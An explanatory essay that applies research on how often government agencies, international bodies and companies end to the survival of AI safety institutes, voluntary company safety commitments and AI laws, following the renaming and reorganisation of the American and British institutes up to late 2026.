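# How long AI safety institutions, company commitments and AI laws last

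## What it means for an institution, a promise or a law to last

In November 2023 the United States founded an AI Safety Institute, an office for testing advanced AI models. The office still exists inside the Department of Commerce, but under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

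Most arrangements for making AI safe are only about three years old. Since 2023, governments have founded institutes to test models, AI companies have promised to test and restrain what they build, and legislatures have passed AI laws. People now plan around these arrangements, usually assuming, without saying so, that they will still exist in five or twenty years. Three years is too short to show whether that assumption is good. Older evidence can help, since political scientists have counted how often governments close agencies and sociologists have followed new firms from their first months. Using this evidence requires deciding carefully what counts as an ending and doing a little arithmetic.

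### Who makes them and who can end them

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain and the United States both created one in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. A minister may be able to remake such a body without a vote. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), a press release, gave the American office its second name and a new list of tasks. Congress could make such changes harder by establishing the office in law. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this and rename the office again, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Abolishing a body established by statute normally takes another statute.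 But Congress also sets funding each year, so it can leave an office with too little money to do its work without ever voting to close it. The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor called "insufficient".

A commitment is an AI company's public promise to do or not do something for safety when no law requires it. The company can drop it. Governments often ask for commitments. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, and in September 2026 President Trump asked for a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact. A frontier safety policy is a more detailed kind of commitment, a company's own written rules tying safeguards to how dangerous its most capable models are. If the policy says how the company may amend it, the company can weaken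 the rules without breaking them.

Legislatures can repeal or amend AI laws, and courts can strike them down. A law may also carry a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An executive order is more fragile because the next president can revoke it alone. In the United States, federal law can also override state laws, which is called preemption. A draft bill that Roll Call described would establish the American testing office in statute and preempt many state AI laws, so it could help the office last longer while ending those state laws early.

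### Ways of ending

The clearest kind of ending is abolition, the formal end of a body, promise or law. In 1995 Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on the effects of new technology. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), a study of why American agencies close, traces the decision to an election that gave Republicans the majority. Many of them had resented the office's move into fields such as health care, which they thought lay outside its charter, but they could do little about it until then.

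A body or rule is replaced when it ends and a successor takes over its work. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its regulatory duties among two new agencies and a restructured old one. This is common because closing an agency seldom removes the government's duty to do its work. When Republicans proposed to eliminate the Department of Energy in 1996, Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that the overwhelming majority of its programs would continue anyway.

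Loss of function is harder to date because no vote or signature marks it. The body or rule still exists on paper but no longer functions because it lacks money, staff, powers or enforcement. A state law that federal law has overridden can stay on the books for decades, and a promise that a company no longer keeps can stay on its website for just as long. The American testing office is at most a partial example. It publishes nothing, but it still evaluates models and has a role in the government's plan for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

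In a change of purpose, or mission drift, the body survives but pursues aims other than those it was founded for. It may keep its staff and budget, or even gain more. Under the 2025 press release, the American office was to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. How far that departs from the founding aims is a matter of judgement, which makes this kind of ending hard to count.

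A legislature can also postpone a law before it takes effect. Suppose it passes a law in 2025 to apply from 2027, then moves the date to 2029. By 2028 the law is three years old and has never bound anyone. If the legislature keeps moving the date, the effect is the same as repeal, even though it never voted to repeal the law.

Whether an institution has lasted therefore depends on the definition. Suppose a government founds an Office for Model Testing in 2024, with forty staff who look for dangerous abilities in new models. In 2026 a minister renames it the AI Growth Office and makes export promotion its main task, though ten of the forty keep testing. In 2029 the government merges the office into a trade agency, and the ten testers move too. A researcher who treats a change of name and function as an ending will record that the office lasted two years, while one who counts only formal abolition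 will record five. A researcher who tracks the testing itself will find it still going on in 2030, with a quarter of the original staff.

Studies have split in this way. Herbert Kaufman, who made the pioneering count of American federal agencies, called an agency dead only when the boundaries around its group of people had disappeared. He found that 15% of the agencies of 1923 had gone by 1973. David Lewis counted a combined change of name and function as a death, and found that only 40% of 426 federal bodies survived the period from 1946 to 1997. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues suspect that Kaufman's choices were somewhat conservative and that Lewis's inflated mortality. Kaufman and Lewis also studied different agencies in different decades, so their definitions can't explain the whole gap.

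*Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) gives two figures for the same population of American trade associations over the same 83 years. If only disbanding counts as ending, 10.6% of the associations ended. The figure rises to 32.7% if it also includes associations that merged, were absorbed, changed into something else or dropped out of the historical record.

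Under Lewis's rule, the American AI office arguably ended in June 2025, when its name and stated tasks changed together, but under Kaufman's it still exists. The later switch to "Super Intelligence" probably doesn't matter under either rule, since it matches an instruction to all federal agencies to use that term for AI (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

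### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

Once a researcher has defined what it means to last, a survival curve shows the share of a group that still exists at each age. It starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard rate is the chance of ending in the next period, given survival so far. If 100 bodies face a hazard of 5% a year, five end in the first year. In the second year 95 remain at risk, so the expected number of endings is 4.75. The number of endings keeps falling each year, even though the hazard for each survivor stays the same.

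With a constant hazard h, the surviving share S falls at a rate proportional to itself: dS/dt = −hS. The solution is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The half-life is the age by which half of the group has ended. Setting exp(−ht) equal to 1/2 gives

half-life = ln 2 / h

For a yearly hazard of 5% that is 0.693 / 0.05, or about 14 years. At the same hazard 61% of the group reach age 10 and 22% reach age 30. (Applying the 5% once a year instead of continuously gives 13.5 years, a difference too small to matter here.)

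The formula assumes that events are independent. *Aggregation Among Binary, Count, and Duration Models* explains that independent events produce this exponential pattern of durations. A body aged forty would then be exactly as likely to close next year as one aged two, which is mostly false for agencies and firms.

If the hazard changes with age, the ht in the formula becomes the sum of the yearly hazards so far. With a hazard of 10% a year for the first five years and 2% a year after that, the half-life is 14.7 years, almost the same as with a steady 5%. But 61% of the group with the changing hazard survive to age five, compared with 78% of the group with the steady hazard, and 37% survive to age thirty, compared with 22%. Groups with similar half-lives can therefore have quite different survival rates at a given age. For AI safety bodies, nearly all of which are three years old or younger,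 the early part of the curve is what has mattered so far.

### The cases missing from the count

Most AI safety bodies still exist, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Lifetime data with this gap is called censored (strictly, right-censored, because the missing part lies at the right-hand end of the timeline).

In a hypothetical example, six institutions all begin in 2006. Three close, after 3, 8 and 15 years, and the other three still exist in 2026, after 20 years. If the rate of closure is constant over time, a researcher can estimate it by dividing the number of closures by the total years all six have existed.

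| Bodies in the count | Endings | Years lived | Yearly hazard | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that have ended (A, B, C) | 3 | 26 | 11.5% | 6 years |
| Only today's survivors (D, E, F) | 0 | 60 | 0% | no end in sight |
| All six | 3 | 86 | 3.5% | about 20 years |

Leaving out D, E and F understates lifetimes, because it counts only bodies that have already closed, and the long-lived ones haven't had time to. Counting only D, E and F overstates lifetimes through survivorship bias, because that group contains no failures. The calculation with all six includes the 20 years the survivors have lived, without assuming when they will close. It is still rough, because it rests on only three closures. The half-life read directly from the data, with no assumption about the hazard, is 15 years, the age at which the third of the six closed. Medical researchers often report this median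 because, as the course text *Duration models* explains, they don't have to wait for the last patient to die.

Dropping the unfinished cases can also hide causes. The same text uses the example of how quickly American states issued shelter-in-place orders in 2020. Eight states, all Republican, never issued one. Party control had no clear effect on speed when those states were left out, but it had by far the largest effect of anything in the model when they were included.

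Survivorship bias can also enter through the starting date. Kaufman began with agencies that existed in 1923, so he missed any that had closed before then. His 15% is a fair closure rate for established agencies but probably too low for new ones. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, find the same problem in research on firms, because most studies had used official registers, which may omit ventures that fail in their first months. A list of the companies that publish frontier safety policies today would be similarly misleading if read as a list of all that ever had one.

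### Why the risk changes with age

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that new organisations fail more often than old ones, and called this the "liability of newness". The members of a new organisation are strangers to one another and have no settled routines for dividing up work. They have to find resources quickly, and few outsiders have a stake in keeping the organisation going. Each of these handicaps eases with time, so the risk of failure should fall. Yang and Aldrich tested this on 1,030 American start-ups, which they traced back to the founders' first steps, and found that the monthly risk of failure fell from about 3.1% at the beginning to 1.5% by the fortieth month.

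The economist Anthony Downs similarly claimed that in government, "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". He reasoned that agencies build ties over the years with the groups they serve, and those groups defend them.

However, the average hazard in a group can fall without any member growing stronger, because the weakest may end first. If half the members each have a constant 20% chance of ending each year and the other half a constant 2% chance, the average hazard starts at 11%. After ten years, most of the fragile half have ended and the average among the survivors is under 5%.

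Carpenter and Lewis disagree with Downs about an agency's early years. Creating an agency is a gamble, they argue, because it may bungle its task or defy the politicians who made it. Closing it is costly and practically irreversible. Politicians rarely get news about it, and the news is usually bad. A sensible politician therefore waits, and closes the agency only when the case against it outweighs both the cost of closing it and the value of waiting for more evidence. If they are right, the risk of closure should start low, rise and then fall. In their data on American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk peaks at five years. In *Duration models*, the risk for federal loan programs peaks at about ten years and is close to zero in the long run.

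Researchers who study firms have reported the same hump, with the risk of failure rising and then falling, and call it a "liability of adolescence". They attribute it to a "honeymoon" in which a new firm lives on its starting resources. Yang and Aldrich found no honeymoon once they included firms' earliest months, and they suspect that earlier researchers began tracking firms too late.

That is persuasive for start-ups but less so for agencies, which begin with a budget and with their founders still in power. That protection lasts only while the founders hold office, and the American institute's founders left office after fourteen months. If the five-year peak applies to safety institutes, those founded in 2023 will reach it in 2028. Neither theory was designed for company promises. A promise can survive without routines, but it may well need someone who will object when the company drops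 it.

### Lasting and being useful

A temporary rule that does its job and expires on schedule has succeeded, while a harmful rule does more harm the longer it stays in force. Survival is also weak evidence of merit. Downs attributes the long lives of agencies to the strength of their allies, and Kuipers and colleagues read Lewis's results as suggesting that the legal design an agency is created with matters more to its survival than how well it performs.

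An institution may sometimes gain prominence and money while losing independence. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the American office that tests AI models to the White House. Some people ABC News cited thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the AI industry.

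## How often agencies, international bodies and companies come to an end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared lists of the agencies inside the American executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the 1923 list, 148 still existed in 1973. The 27 losses work out at about 0.3% a year, and at that rate half of the agencies would last more than two centuries.

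*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports Kaufman's result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies. The 421 are all the agencies that existed in either 1923 or 1973, and 246 of them were created after 1923 and counted only because they lasted until 1973. Lewis's first objection is that this method misses agencies that both opened and closed between those years. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1946 would not appear, and Washington set up and wound down many agencies during the Depression and the Second World War. His second objection is that Kaufman looked only inside executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones.

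### Counting from creation

Lewis started from births instead. The *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, has an appendix of agencies that have ended since 1933. From the manual he compiled 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory commissions, bodies shared with other countries, educational and research institutions, and offices too small for the manual to list. (A safety institute with a few dozen researchers might have failed two of those tests.)

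By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended. Lewis reports this as 62%, the figure people usually quote, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports. Lewis's main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, one for each year that each agency existed. Dividing the endings by those years gives a hazard of 3.9% a year, nearly twelve times Kaufman's.

Lewis looked for causes with a Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as it was under divided government. War multiplied it by about two and a half, which Lewis attributes to presidents reorganising the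 government to mobilise.

The agencies most at risk were created under full control by one party and later faced full control by the other. Lewis estimates that together these conditions raise the hazard by 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentages, although effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying his published coefficients gives a hazard nearly five times that of an agency facing none of these conditions. His survival curves show that such agencies are about 20% less likely to reach age ten and 25% less likely to reach age thirty.

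The American AI Safety Institute began under a Democratic president and a Republican House. From January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In the simpler of Lewis's models, that change alone multiplies the hazard of termination by about 3.3. This figure excludes the extra risk he finds under Republican presidents generally.

### Whether those agencies really died

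Part of the gap between Kaufman and Lewis comes from Lewis's looser definition of an ending, which included agencies whose name, location and functions had all changed. Three science agencies in the Interior Department that Republicans promised to close in 1994 show how broad this definition is. The Geological Survey, which dates from 1879, carried on as before. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its work. The National Biological Service stopped existing as an independent agency, but most of its people and tasks moved to the Geological Survey. A count of agencies that ended treats the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service the same, even though most of the Service's work continued.

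Lewis applied a similar rule to births. He treated the National Archives and Records Service as a new agency in 1949 because it had a new name, a new parent and added duties, although it kept much of the earlier archives agency's character. A single reorganisation can therefore count as both a death and a birth in this kind of data.

In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies of agency survival and found that the definitions differed too much to pool the results. They attribute the differences to what researchers want to explain. Political scientists who study control over the bureaucracy treat almost any restructuring as an ending, because each one is an act of political will. Researchers who study how organisations adapt count an ending only when the body disbands. Only the first group could count the Dutch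 air traffic agency's 1998 name change as an ending. Kuipers and her co-authors propose dropping the word "termination" and coding every transition separately, so that others can apply a strict or a loose definition to the same data.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples rather than from Lewis's coding. When Carpenter and Lewis returned to his data in 2004, they described a stricter rule, which counted an agency as ended only if its staff and organisation had changed as well as its name and functions. They also dropped temporary agencies, two courts and some entries that Lewis had misclassified. The share of agencies that had ended fell only from 59% to 57% (227 of 398).

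Lewis also argues that ending an agency matters even if its work usually continues, because an agency's place in government and the number of political appointees running it determine who can influence it. Moving the same staff and duties closer to the White House may change what they produce.

### Why politicians might wait before closing an agency

Carpenter and Lewis's argument that politicians wait for evidence before closing an agency rests on a mathematical model with definite steps.

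A politician who creates an agency doesn't know how good it will be, only how much trouble an average agency causes. The agency can defect, by doing something its creators did not want, or fail at something everybody wanted. It defects more often the further its preferences are from the politician's. Defections and failures are Poisson events, meaning that they occur independently at a steady average rate. If an agency defects at a rate of δ per year, its chance of going t years without defecting is exp(−δt). An agency that defects once every five years on average has a 37% chance of a clean record at age five, so the politician learns little from a few quiet years.

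Each event costs her something, and she keeps a running total. Write Z(t) for the losses the agency has caused by age t, and λ for the yearly loss from an average agency. Her evidence against this particular agency is the excess

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Closing the agency has a cost C, which includes severance pay, disruption, and favours to the people who would otherwise block the closure. Waiting for more evidence also has some value, W. She closes it the first time that

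S(t) > C + W

Suppose an average agency costs her 2 units a year, C is 5 and W is 1. An agency that costs 4 units a year builds up an excess of about 2 a year and reaches the threshold of 6 after roughly three years. One that costs 1 unit a year moves further from the threshold as it ages, so only an early run of disasters could close it. The hazard therefore rises from zero as the bad agencies build up excess costs, then falls once most of them have closed, leaving some that never reach the threshold.

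The model also predicts that anything raising C will protect agencies. Closures cost money in the short run, so there should be fewer when the government has a large deficit. There should also be fewer under divided government, because the two parties have to bargain over a closure.

The data fit the hump, but they don't clearly place its peak at year five. Carpenter and Lewis estimated the hazard separately for each year of age. Among the early years, it was highest in years two and five, and they could not tell which of the two was higher. The hazard in year five was clearly higher than in several later years, including nine and ten. The estimates for years eighteen and nineteen were about as high as for year five, but few agencies in the data were that old. The rise from year one to year five is barely significant at the 10% level, and not at the usual 5%. Smooth curves fitted to the same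 data put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years, and Carpenter and Lewis give it as five in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion. In his 2002 article, Lewis called his results on the shape of the hazard inconclusive.

If the risk of closure peaks between two and twelve years after founding, it will peak for bodies founded in 2023 at some point between 2025 and 2035. The evidence does not support singling out 2028.

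Carpenter and Lewis tested a simpler explanation for the hump, that an agency is safe while the coalition that created it still holds power. The hump remained after they added measures of party turnover to the model. They did not test their theory's most direct prediction, that closures come soon after visible scandals or failures, which would have required a record of such events at each agency.

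The political prediction held up in Carpenter and Lewis's main models. Agencies had a hazard more than 60% higher when one party controlled both branches, although the effect lost statistical significance when they measured politicians' ideology instead of their party. The budget result is more surprising, because politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. Based on the published coefficient, an improvement of about $100 billion in the budget balance (in 1995 dollars) is associated with a hazard roughly 50% higher. But governments with money to spend may also create large new agencies that absorb old ones, as the federal drug enforcement agency did when it replaced four earlier bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the budget effect shrank, and it lost statistical significance in one of three models. Another study in the 2017 review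 tested the claim and found no clear effect. It is therefore safer to say that deficits don't clearly make closure more likely than to say that they protect agencies.

### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

Britain offers a better test of whether politicians learn, because one large group of its agencies had published performance targets. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government began creating executive agencies, which deliver services such as registering land or granting patents under a chief executive with some freedom to manage. Most remain legally part of their ministry, and ministers can create them without a new law. Each agency's framework document comes up for review every five years, and the ministry can then decide whether to keep the agency.

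*Agencification in the UK* (James, Moseley and colleagues, 2011) counted 217 executive agencies created between 1988 and 2010, of which about 131 had ended. Of these, 37% merged with other bodies to form a new agency, 26% had their functions absorbed by another public body or a department, 18% changed legal form, 12% were privatised and 5% were replaced by new agencies. The government stopped doing the work in only 2% of cases, or two or three agencies. If British practice is any guide, the founders of a government body have more reason to fear a merger into something with other priorities than outright abolition.

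*The Politics of Agency Death*, by four of the same researchers (James, Petrovsky and colleagues), used survival models to study which executive agencies ministers chose to end between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media coverage. Missing targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. The rate of endings was high, at 109 of 153 agencies, and Kuipers and her co-authors suspect that the definition, which counts the end of an agency's governance structure, is biased towards finding discontinuity.

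This counts against the idea that politicians weigh up an agency's record and close the bad ones. It does not refute Carpenter and Lewis outright, because in their model politicians react to damaging public trouble, which may have little to do with annual targets, and also close agencies whose competent work they dislike. But a new minister can close an agency to make a mark without having learned anything about its performance. British governments scrapped hundreds of public bodies in the thirteen years or so after 2010. According to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, said that ministers had not properly appreciated what bodies such as Public Health England and the Audit Commission did before scrapping them. Advisory bodies fared worst, with their number falling from 500 in 2010 to just over 100.

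### Regulators and other bodies at arm's length

Unlike executive agencies, which are supposed to do what ministers want, some British public bodies exist to keep ministers at a distance, including regulators, grant-giving councils and expert committees. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 such bodies over the period 1985 to 2008. Britain has no official list of closures, so they searched the government's yearly directories for bodies missing from two consecutive editions, then checked each case against parliamentary records and newspapers. They found 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4% a year, almost twice the rate in Lewis's American data.

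Their definition is broad and includes mergers, replacements and some name changes. They defend it by arguing that investors and the public trust a particular named body because of its record, and that when a government merges or renames it, its successor has to earn that trust again, even if every employee keeps their job. Television broadcasters, for example, could no longer rely on what they knew of the Independent Television Commission after 2003, when the government merged it with four other regulators to form Ofcom.

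Greasley and Hanretty found that the ideological distance between the government that founded a British agency and the government of the day made almost no difference to the agency's risk of being closed. They had expected a change of government to put agencies at great risk, because a party with a majority in Parliament faces few obstacles to closing them. Right-wing governments closed more agencies in ordinary times, whoever had founded them, while left-wing governments closed more when public debt was high. Higher debt raised the risk for agencies in their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones.

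A body's purpose had a larger effect than any of these factors. Regulators were closed at about half the rate of bodies set up to represent consumers and other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that closing a regulator makes the government less credible to the people who relied on it. Their example is the Food Standards Agency, which a Labour government founded in 2000 after a decade of food scares. Press reports in 2010 suggested that the new coalition government might abolish it. It survived, but lost its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. A simple count of closures would miss this loss of responsibilities and class the agency as a success throughout.

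The two British results do not necessarily conflict, because they come from different measures and different sets of agencies. In one set, ministers end their predecessors' work, while in the other political distance does not matter. A new minister from the same party can still want a fresh start, which a measure of left and right will miss. Greasley and Hanretty also left executive agencies out of their data. Ministers may act on their own wishes only where closure is easy. Greasley and Hanretty also suggest that parties that expect to alternate in office may leave each other's agencies open to avoid retaliation. Alternatively, agencies may adapt so much to each new government that it has no need to close them, in which case a low closure rate would be a sign of lost independence.

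### International organisations

International organisations might be expected to last longer because no single owner can shut them down. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced intergovernmental organisations back to 1815 and found that more than a third of them no longer exist. That is a lower share than in the American or British agency data, over a much longer period. Most of the organisations date from after 1945, though, so most have been at risk of closing for much less than two centuries.

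International organisations can survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray looked at whether regional economic organisations, such as trade blocs, were making progress on the tasks their members had given them. About 52% were alive and working, and nearly 10% were essentially dead. She called the other 38% zombies, meaning that they kept operating without making progress. Counting only the dead organisations would therefore miss about four-fifths of the failures. Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations do better when they have some freedom to make policy and are based in places where capable people want to live.

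Carpenter and Lewis left out of their American count any agency that had lost its function without formally closing, because they considered this rare in the United States and often followed soon by closure anyway. That may be true of federal agencies, whose budgets come up for a vote every year, but it evidently isn't true of bodies that many governments fund and no single government controls.

### Companies

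A company's promise depends on the company's survival, and companies do not last especially long. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009 and found a typical half-life of about ten years, with little variation between industries. They counted a firm as dead when it stopped reporting sales for any reason, and corrected for firms that were still alive at the end of the period.

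The hazard was also roughly constant with age, so the simple exponential formula fits these firms better than it fits agencies. This is compatible with Yang and Aldrich's finding that risk falls with age among start-ups, because a firm has usually survived its riskiest months by the time it goes public.

Many of these companies ended through mergers or takeovers, after which their products and most of their staff may carry on under a new owner. The buyer takes over the firm's contracts, but it can let a voluntary safety promise lapse without an announcement because the promise is not a contract.

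### The rates side by side

The hazards below are the number of endings divided by the total years at risk. For British executive agencies, the total is an estimate of about 2,200 agency-years, based on linear interpolation between the numbers of agencies that James and colleagues give: none in 1988, 139 in 1998, around 125 in 2006 and around 90 in 2010. The 2017 review has lower yearly figures for several of these studies, such as 1.2% for Lewis, because it divides the share that ended by the number of calendar years. That method treats an agency founded in 1990 as if it had been at risk since 1946. The half-lives assume a constant hazard, which is reasonable only for the companies.

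| Group and source | What counts as an end | Ended | Yearly hazard | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies in executive departments, alive in 1923 (Kaufman) | The boundary around the agency's people disappears | 27 of 175 by 1973 | 0.3% | over 200 years |
| US agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 251 of 426 | 3.9% | 18 years |
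| The same, without temporary bodies (Carpenter and Lewis) | As above, with a change of staff and organisation too | 227 of 398 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| British executive agencies created 1988–2010 (James and colleagues) | Merger, absorption, privatisation, replacement, new legal form or abolition | about 131 of 217 | about 6% | about 12 years |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 (Greasley and Hanretty) | Any break in identity, including mergers and some renamings | 420 of 723 | 7.4% | 9 years |
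| Intergovernmental organisations since 1815 (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | The organisation no longer exists | more than a third | not available | not available |
| Regional economic organisations (Gray) | Death, or operating without progress | nearly 10% dead, 38% zombies | not available | not available |
| Listed North American companies, 1950–2009 (Daepp and colleagues) | The firm stops reporting sales, including after a takeover | not available | about 7% | about 10 years |

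## What has happened to the government safety institutes

The British and American safety institutes, the two oldest, are both still open. In three years the American one has had three names and several directors, and the government department that housed the British one no longer exists. Counting only abolitions would miss these changes.

### The American office

The Biden administration founded the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Its job was to test advanced models before and after release and to research model security, deepfake detection and good practice, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Within 74 days the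 institute had also hired Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on making AI systems behave as intended, as head of AI safety.

The institute had $10 million for 2024/25. CFG saw the institute's dependence on yearly funding as a weakness compared with Britain's institute, whose funding the government had promised to maintain until 2030.

Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. In June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed inside NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements with companies, and still tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but deepfakes were no longer on its list of work. In his press release, Lutnick also told the office to compare American models with those of rival countries, look for backdoors in foreign ones, and resist foreign regulation of American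 technology, none of which its founders had asked for.

Most of the tasks on the new list still involve testing. A scientist who checks whether a model could help someone make a pathogen does the same work whether the minister in charge calls the aim safety or national security. Resisting foreign regulation is different, because the office's own test results might support such rules.

The budget was still the same in November 2026, so inflation has reduced its value while the models have become far more capable. ABC News reported that the office has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Other staff have left too.

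By August 2026 the office had stopped publishing its reports on how safely individual AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. AI companies can have reason to support the office because testing is voluntary, and a company whose model does well can cite the results if the government publishes them.

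How much the AI office's silence matters depends on who its tests are for. ABC News compared the office to the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards. If that agency stopped publishing, it could still warn the president about a dangerous car, but buyers would learn nothing. The AI office is in roughly that position.

The office's third name came from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). As far as public reports show, the office's tasks and funding stayed the same.

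A change in who directs the center may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center, so it isn't clear what the arrangement involves. The plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, which Reuters relayed in October, also suggests that the center may be taking more direction from the White House.

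Closeness to the president might bring the office prominence and money, which is a serious argument for the arrangement because the office is weak and needs a patron. In November it was too early to expect a bigger budget, which Congress would have to approve anyway. But publishing has also halted, so if someone in the White House did soften a finding, nobody outside the government would have an earlier published version to compare it with. The arrangement is also informal and leaves no legal trace, so a researcher working from official directories, as Lewis did, would conclude that the office had never moved.

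### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" in its second progress report, and it hired quickly. By CFG's count, it published its first progress report after 81 days, by which time it had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI labs. It soon tripled that total. One recruit, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

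In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its staff, work and chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, carried over. Eight months later Sunak lost an election to Labour. CFG thought at the time that Labour's promise of binding rules for AI developers might damage the institute's relations with the companies, which voluntarily let it test their models. Labour did not deliver those rules in its first two years, so the institute stayed on good terms with the companies but still had no legal powers.

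Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. The priorities he listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that the work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which other parts of his department dealt with. He also announced a new team to work jointly with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and partnerships with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national cyber security agency.

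Kyle held that only the name had changed. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, disagreed. It saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where the systems would themselves create security risks.

The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. The AI Security Institute's website lists research on cyber misuse and safeguards against misuse, but also on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), on how AI could influence people's views, and on how society can adapt. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in June it published a five-language benchmark based on the ways users probe an AI system's identity. Neither is about weapons or crime. Some evidence points the other way. The institute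 for a time had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its website does not list bias and discrimination as a research area.

#### The end of its parent department

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created less than three and a half years earlier. The department had survived the change of party in 2024, but not the change from one Labour prime minister to the next. Ministers tended to end their predecessors' executive agencies in much the same way.

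The Institute for Government described a three-way split, with science and innovation going to the business department, digital matters to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government. In practice, ministers also divided responsibility for AI. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department took AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while the AI minister was to serve in two departments. Nearly two months after the announcement, a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department, and some staff did not know where they would be working.

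The institute was luckier, because the government decided its place at the start. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from 22 July, it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Koopman places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Burnham's own staff and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Either way, the institute is now much closer to the head of government. It has also left a department that both promoted and tested AI. But the same central office houses a new AI Taskforce whose job includes unlocking AI's "opportunities" for growth, so the institute is still not fully separate from the promotion of AI.

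The UK AI Security Institute's directors are now Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons, and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

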